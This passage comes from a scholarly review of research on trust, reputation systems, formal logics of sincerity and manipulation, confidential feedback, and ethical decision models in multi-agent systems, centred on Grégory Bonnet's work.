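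Informed judgments give a dishonest agent another opportunity to deceive, because the judge has to find out what that agent believes. Cointe and colleagues mention shared knowledge, communication and inference as possible ways to do this, but do not cover them in their paper. Little John could give money to a rich friend and, if Robin asked, say he had thought the friend was poor. The 2016 model has no defence against this lie, though Bonnet's logic of trust in sincerity, first published in 2018, addresses when to believe what another agent says.

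### Virtues in hedonic games

In 2018 Vallée and colleagues added ethics to hedonic games, whose manipulation Vallée and Bonnet had studied earlier. They represent a virtue as a rule about whose preferences an agent considers before changing groups. They build these rules from simple conditions, such as whether the agent prefers the move, whether the group it joins does, and whether the group it leaves does. One co-author, Thibault de Swarte, had also worked on the ETHICAA report.

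In their car-sharing example, Alice rides with Charles, and Bob rides with David. Bob would rather join Alice and Charles, so the division isn't Nash stable. But Bob follows a rule they call hedonism, under which he moves only if he, the passengers he joins and those he leaves all prefer it. Charles would rather ride with only Alice, and David doesn't want to be left alone, so Bob stays with David.

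The other three follow different rules. Alice values liberty and changes cars only if nobody else loses by it. Charles is an egoist and considers only his own preferences. David is an altruist and changes cars only if everyone else prefers it, whatever he wants. Under these rules nobody changes cars, so the division is stable.

No agent judges another here, and the rules don't specify whether egoism is worse than altruism. Bob's rule relies on what the other passengers say they want, so they could influence his choice by lying.

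### How far the reputation work led to the ethics

The clearest sign of a connection between Bonnet's work on reliability and on ethics is the title of Bonnet's habilitation, the French qualification for supervising doctoral research. An online list of Bonnet's publications dates it to 2018 and gives the title as *Fiabilité, honnêteté et éthique dans les systèmes d'agents autonomes*, which means that it covers how reliable, honest and ethical autonomous agents are. By then Bonnet was presenting the three subjects together. But a habilitation usually looks back over years of research, so the title is weak evidence that the work on reliability led to the work on ethics.

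The citations suggest more distance between the work on ethical judgment and the work on reputation. The 2016 judgment paper cites no research on reputation systems, not even Bonnet's own. Its references are mainly to moral philosophy, psychology and earlier research on machine ethics. *Éthique collective* cites no research on reputation systems either, although it suggests that a group could combine its members' judgments into an "ethical reputation".

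The dates suggest that Bonnet's work on ethical judgment overlapped with his work on reliability. ETHICAA's grant number points to a 2013 call for projects, when he was still publishing on collusion and had not yet published on credibility filters.

Trust became an explicit part of the ethics work in 2017. In *Jugement éthique*, Cointe and colleagues write that an agent can build a relationship of trust by taking its judgments into account in later dealings. In their slides on cooperation from the same year, they describe trust as a problem that cooperation can't avoid. In his 2023 lecture, Bonnet explains how judgments become images and then trust, but he doesn't mention the reputation papers.

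In both models, an agent observes others, evaluates what they do, updates its trust and chooses whom to deal with. An image is the share of an agent's conduct that is good, much like the estimate behind a BetaReputation score. The models may be similar because both deal with repeated encounters between strangers. But an image lacks two main features of BetaReputation, feedback from witnesses and caution when evidence is thin.

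The evidence is consistent with two parallel lines of research that came to share the idea of trust. Bonnet's experience with reputation may well have encouraged the interest in choosing partners, already present in the 2015 paper, but none of these publications credits that experience. A working "ethical reputation" would connect the two lines much more closely, because agents would have to rely on one another's reports, and colluders could praise their accomplices' ethics as easily as their services.

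## Defining manipulation and protecting witnesses, 2018 onwards

A witness can mislead other agents by lying or by being mistaken. Vallée and Bonnet's credibility filters treat both the same, because they measure only how far a report differs from the judge's own experience. From 2018 Bonnet worked with Christopher Leturc, also at Caen, on logics that can distinguish lies from mistakes.

### Trust in another agent's sincerity

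Most earlier logics of trust deal with reliability. In Churn-Jung Liau's logic of 2003, for example, an agent that trusts another's judgment on a statement, and hears the statement from it, can believe the statement. Leturc and Bonnet (2018), in *A Normal Modal Logic for Trust in the Sincerity*, describe a kind of trust that supports a weaker conclusion:

Tᵢⱼ p ⇒ BᵢBⱼ p

Here Tᵢⱼ p means that agent i trusts agent j's sincerity about statement p, and B stands for belief. In words, if i trusts j's sincerity about p, then i believes that j believes p. One of the two logics in *Trust, Belief and Honesty* (2015) already contained this principle.

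An agent can therefore think that someone is a good mechanic and still trust the sincerity of another agent who denies it. Similarly, Robin Hood can believe Little John when he says he thought a man was poor, and judge Little John accordingly, while still thinking the man is rich.

A second principle rules out trusting an agent that contradicts itself:

Tᵢⱼ p ⇒ ¬Tᵢⱼ ¬p

If agent i trusts agent j's sincerity about p, it can't also trust j's sincerity about the opposite of p. But it can trust the sincerity of two agents that contradict each other, since both may be sincere and one of them wrong. In Liau's logic, by contrast, an agent can't trust two sources that disagree, but it can trust one source on both p and its opposite, which is useful when it asks a question without knowing what the answer will be.

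The logic does not represent time, so a designer would have to treat "this provider was good in May" and "this provider was good in June" as different statements. Otherwise, an honest witness that changed its assessment after a provider began to cheat would seem to contradict itself.

Trust in sincerity also doesn't pass along a chain. If i trusts j's sincerity when j says that it trusts k's sincerity about p, then i can conclude that j believes that k believes p, but not that k is sincere, because k may have fooled j. Reputation does pass along such chains in EigenTrust, which is a less cautious design.

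Leturc and Bonnet work out what follows once one agent trusts another. The only test they give for deciding when to trust is a ban on self-contradiction, and a consistent liar would pass it.

### What counts as manipulation

In the reputation papers, manipulation is strategic behaviour that distorts the system for the manipulator's benefit. In *A Deliberate BIAT Logic for Modeling Manipulations*, Leturc and Bonnet (2020) draw on work in the social sciences to give a stricter definition, under which one agent manipulates another if it deliberately uses that agent as an instrument and makes sure to conceal this from it.

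The definition depends on what an agent does deliberately, which existing logics of action did not capture in the way Leturc and Bonnet wanted. They give the example of a driver who crashes a car on purpose to claim the insurance, killing somebody. In an earlier logic of deliberate action, the driver would also have deliberately caused the death, because it follows from the crash and would not have happened otherwise. They therefore use two operators, Eᵢ φ, which means that i's actions lead to φ, even as a side effect, and Eᵈᵢ φ, which means that i deliberately brings φ about. The "BIAT" in the title stands for "bringing it about that".

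The deliberate operator follows these rules:

- Whatever an agent deliberately brings about is an effect of its actions, and so it is true.
- No agent deliberately brings about something that is true by logic alone.
- An agent knows what it is deliberately bringing about and what it is not.
- If an agent deliberately brings about two things, it deliberately brings about the combination. The reverse doesn't hold: someone who deliberately eats a hazelnut cake doesn't deliberately eat the hazelnuts and the dough separately.

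Together with operators for knowledge (K) and belief (B), these make up the logic KBE. One form of manipulation in it is

Eᵈᵢ (Eⱼ φ ∧ ¬Kⱼ Eᵈᵢ Eⱼ φ)

In words, i deliberately brings it about that j does φ and that j doesn't know i is deliberately making it do so. The full formula also allows for anything else i is deliberately doing at the same time.

Leturc and Bonnet apply this to an online seller who tells a customer that the product is the best available, that the customer can trust the seller about its quality, and that the customer is free to check. They note that telling people they are free to choose can make them more likely to comply. Here φ is "the customer buys the product". The seller builds trust to get the sale and the customer buys, so the seller has deliberately brought about the purchase. The customer can't tell this situation from one in which the seller had no such plan.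 If the seller also meant to keep the customer from knowing about the plan, both parts of the formula hold and the seller has manipulated the customer. If the customer knew about the plan and bought anyway, the second part would not hold.

Three distinctions give eight forms of manipulation. The manipulator may want the victim to do something or to refrain from it, and the victim's behaviour may or may not have to be deliberate. The manipulator may also keep the victim from knowing about the plan or from even believing that there is one. An eclipse attack, in which a hacker cuts one machine off from a peer-to-peer network without the machine detecting it, is an example of preventing an action.

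KBE separates manipulation from related behaviour by what the first agent, i, deliberately brings about:

| Behaviour | What i deliberately brings about | Formula, in its simplest form |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | j acts without knowing that i is deliberately making it act | Eᵈᵢ (Eⱼ φ ∧ ¬Kⱼ Eᵈᵢ Eⱼ φ) |
| Coercion | j deliberately acts and knows that i is making it do so | Eᵈᵢ (Eᵈⱼ φ ∧ Kⱼ Eᵈᵢ Eᵈⱼ φ) |
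| Persuasion | j believes something | Eᵈᵢ Bⱼ φ |
| Deception by hiding the source | j believes something without knowing that i is deliberately making it believe it | Eᵈᵢ (Bⱼ φ ∧ ¬Kⱼ Eᵈᵢ Bⱼ φ) |
| Deception by a credible lie | j believes something without knowing that i believes the opposite | Bᵢ ¬φ ∧ Eᵈᵢ (Bⱼ φ ∧ ¬Kⱼ Bᵢ ¬φ) |

Leturc and Bonnet's formula for coercion is too broad. They describe coercion as influence through pressure and give the example of a robber with a gun, but nothing in the formula represents pressure. The formula would classify a diner's successful request for the salt as coercion, because the diner deliberately gets a friend to pass it and makes sure the friend knows this.

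The formula for manipulation covers only successful manipulation, because whatever an agent deliberately brings about must be true. If a filter rejects a colluder's false report and nobody acts on it, the colluder has manipulated nobody in this sense, though the report would still count as an attack in the reputation papers. The formula also excludes people who manipulate others out of habit without realising it, because agents must know what they are deliberately doing.

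By a theorem of KBE, if i deliberately gets j to do φ, then i's own actions lead to φ. Leturc and Bonnet conclude that a manipulator shares responsibility for illegal acts that its victim commits. But the theorem uses the weaker operator E, so it doesn't establish that the manipulator deliberately committed the act.

Leturc and Bonnet prove that KBE is sound and complete, as they had done for the logic of sincerity. Every formula that the rules can prove is true in every situation that fits the logic's assumptions (soundness), and the rules can prove every formula that is true in all those situations (completeness). The proofs show that the rules match the meanings given to the operators, but not that the definition of manipulation is a good one. They also don't provide a way to detect manipulators. To apply the formula to the seller, an observer must already know what the seller intended,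 which a manipulator tries to hide.

Leturc and Bonnet developed the account in a 67-page article, *Reasoning about manipulation in multi-agent systems* (2022), which also relates their definition to how other fields of computer science study manipulation. They wrote a related paper, *Influencing Choices by Changing Beliefs*, with Emiliano Lorini and Giovanni Sartor. It connects persuasion to action by describing how one agent, like the seller, can change the other's beliefs and thereby its choices.

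### Keeping feedback confidential

Honest witnesses may also stay silent. Most feedback on online marketplaces is positive, which Bonnet and colleagues attribute to fear of retaliation, since someone who receives a bad rating can see who gave it. Cryptography can hide the witness's name, but a seller whose reputation drops just after a sale can still guess who complained. Hiding the feedback itself would prevent this, but agents could no longer check how the system computes reputations, and false feedback and collusion would become easier.

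Bonnet, Laurent Vercouter and Damien Lelerre looked for a compromise in a 2019 conference paper and the 2022 article. In their system, agents send their ratings to a central authority, which blurs and delays the ratings before using them to compute reputations.

The authority blurs a rating by adding a random number drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. These errors largely cancel out over many ratings. On a rating scale from −1 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 typically shifts the average of 100 ratings by only about 0.05.

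The simplest way to delay ratings would be to hold each one for a random time. If the possible delays span 10 time steps and two sales are 2 steps apart, the chance that the seller can't tell which rating belongs to which sale is ((10 − 2)/10)² = 64%. A seller could reduce this chance to zero by leaving at least 10 steps between sales.

Bonnet and colleagues therefore have the authority release ratings in batches. It keeps a separate queue for each pair of witness and provider. Once η1 queues have each reached η2 ratings, it picks η4 of them at random and releases the η3 oldest ratings from each. In their example, the authority waits until three queues hold three ratings each, then releases the two oldest ratings from two of them.

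Suppose a provider knows all these settings and what is in the queues, and guesses at random which transaction a rating belongs to. Its chance of being right is

p = 1 / (η3 × |A*|)

where |A*| is the number of queues about that provider that are long enough for release. With two ratings released per queue and three such queues, the chance is 1/(2 × 3), or about 17%.

This figure understates the risk for a witness who fears retaliation. The provider only has to identify the witness, not the transaction, to take revenge, and the proof of the formula shows that the chance of identifying the witness is 1/|A*|, or 33% in this example. If only one queue is long enough, the provider knows who the witness is.

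The formula also assumes that the provider ignores the values of the ratings. If it could see individual ratings, a provider that had served one client terribly and the others well could look for the bad rating. A rating of −0.8 among ratings of 0.8 would stand out clearly if the noise had a standard deviation of 0.2, but much less if the standard deviation were 2.0.

The queues may also hold back the complaints that the system is meant to encourage. If a client gets bad service once and never returns, its queue holds a single rating, which the authority doesn't release unless the queue grows. In the experiments, a client had to rate the same provider at least five times before any of its ratings counted.

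### What noise and delay do to reputations

Bonnet and colleagues tested the system with 50 agents, running 10 simulations of 1,000 time steps per experiment. At every step, each agent chose a partner, dealt with it and rated it. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.2, 0.5, 1.0 or 2.0, and they paired longer delays with stronger noise. They tested noise and delay separately and together, with both reputation functions and all three selection policies.

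They measured distance, which is the share of pairs of agents that the reputations put in the wrong order, and regret. They define regret as the gain an agent would have had from the partner with the best reputation, minus the gain it actually had. The usual comparison is with the best available partner. Taken literally, their definition gives no regret to an agent that always chose the provider with the best reputation, even if that provider were terrible.

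With BetaReputation, noise generally increased distance and regret, and delay made both take longer to settle. The effects were smallest and most predictable under epsilon-greedy selection, so the three conclude that the system is usable with BetaReputation if agents choose partners that way.

Under UCB, longer delays unexpectedly reduced regret. Bonnet and colleagues explain that the delays weaken UCB's exploration bonus, so agents almost always choose the best-reputed provider. By their definition of regret, choosing this provider would reduce it whether or not the agents got better service.

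With EigenTrust, moderate noise improved results under epsilon-greedy and softmax. The three authors suggest that small disturbances spread out EigenTrust's closely packed values, making agents easier to tell apart. It isn't obvious why random disturbances should tend to put agents in the right order, and they leave a theoretical analysis to future work. Delay also helped stabilise UCB, which normally oscillates with EigenTrust, because a large batch of ratings suddenly separates the agents.

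No agent in the experiments lies, takes revenge or tries to identify a witness, and none withholds a bad rating out of fear. The results therefore measure how much accuracy honest agents lose through confidentiality, but not how well confidentiality protects them or whether it leads them to give more negative feedback.

Noise could also make liars harder to catch. Suppose a judge's observations of a provider have a standard deviation of 0.25, and an honest witness's observations have the same mean and standard deviation. If the authority adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the witness's ratings rises to about 0.56. Under Vallée and Bonnet's 2015 credibility test, the divergence would be about 0.40, enough to reject the honest report if it had five or more observations. A judge that knew how much noise the authority had added could correct for it, but would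 then need more observations to tell a lie from an honest report.

### Later work on coalitions and ethics

The confidentiality article is the last paper on reputation systems in Bonnet's dblp list, which runs to August 2024. The list also includes several recent papers with Josselin Guéneron on how agents form coalitions. Some are about whether agents that play repeatedly should explore unfamiliar coalitions. A similar question about single partners came up in the earlier bandit papers.

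Bonnet also continued to work on ethics. Leturc and Bonnet (2024) combine logic with argumentation, in which a program reaches a decision by working out which arguments defeat others. When arguments attack each other only through logical contradiction, any argument that attacks another is also attacked, so dilemmas are hard to settle. They add attacks based on conflicts between notions such as obligation, choice and moral worth, which an argument can make without being attacked itself.

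Stojanovski, Bourdache and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Markov Decision Processes with Moral Worth as Rewards*, take a numerical approach. Bonnet is a co-author, and the group had introduced the model in French in *Processus de décision markoviens éthiques* (2023). A Markov decision process is a standard model of planning, in which an agent's actions move it between states with certain probabilities and earn it rewards. Here the rewards are moral. Each move may promote or violate values that the agent regards as good, such as honesty, or bad, such as greed. The agent counts the good and harm it causes and how much of each it later undoes. It first looks for the plans with the lowest value of

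harm caused − (1 − ε) × harm repaired

where ε is between 0 and 1, and then chooses among them by the good they do. Because of ε, repairing harm never fully makes up for causing it.

In an example from Stojanovski and colleagues, one plan causes 1 unit of harm, a second causes 2 and repairs 1, and a third causes 2 and repairs none. With ε = 0.1, their harm scores are 1, 1.1 and 2, so the agent chooses the first plan, although the third does the most good. Avoiding harm takes strict priority over doing good, so an agent would give up any amount of good to avoid slightly more harm. Stojanovski and colleagues chose this order to stop the agent from using harm as a means to a greater good. The 2024 paper presents no experiments.

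*Un modèle éthique pour les MDP multi-agents*, Stojanovski's slides on work that Bonnet co-supervised, extends the model to several agents. Each agent has an "empathy" coefficient between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight it gives to other agents' values. In one example, Anna learns that Bob is lying to Claire. Bob cares more about privacy than truth, so if Anna takes his values into account, she won't tell Claire.

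Stojanovski tested the model on a problem in which four agents share out necessities and luxuries. Hunger and waste are bad values, and enjoying luxuries is a good one. The empathy coefficient affected the results. The model takes each agent's values as given, but in an open system an agent like Bob could exaggerate how much he values privacy so that an empathetic agent would keep his secret.
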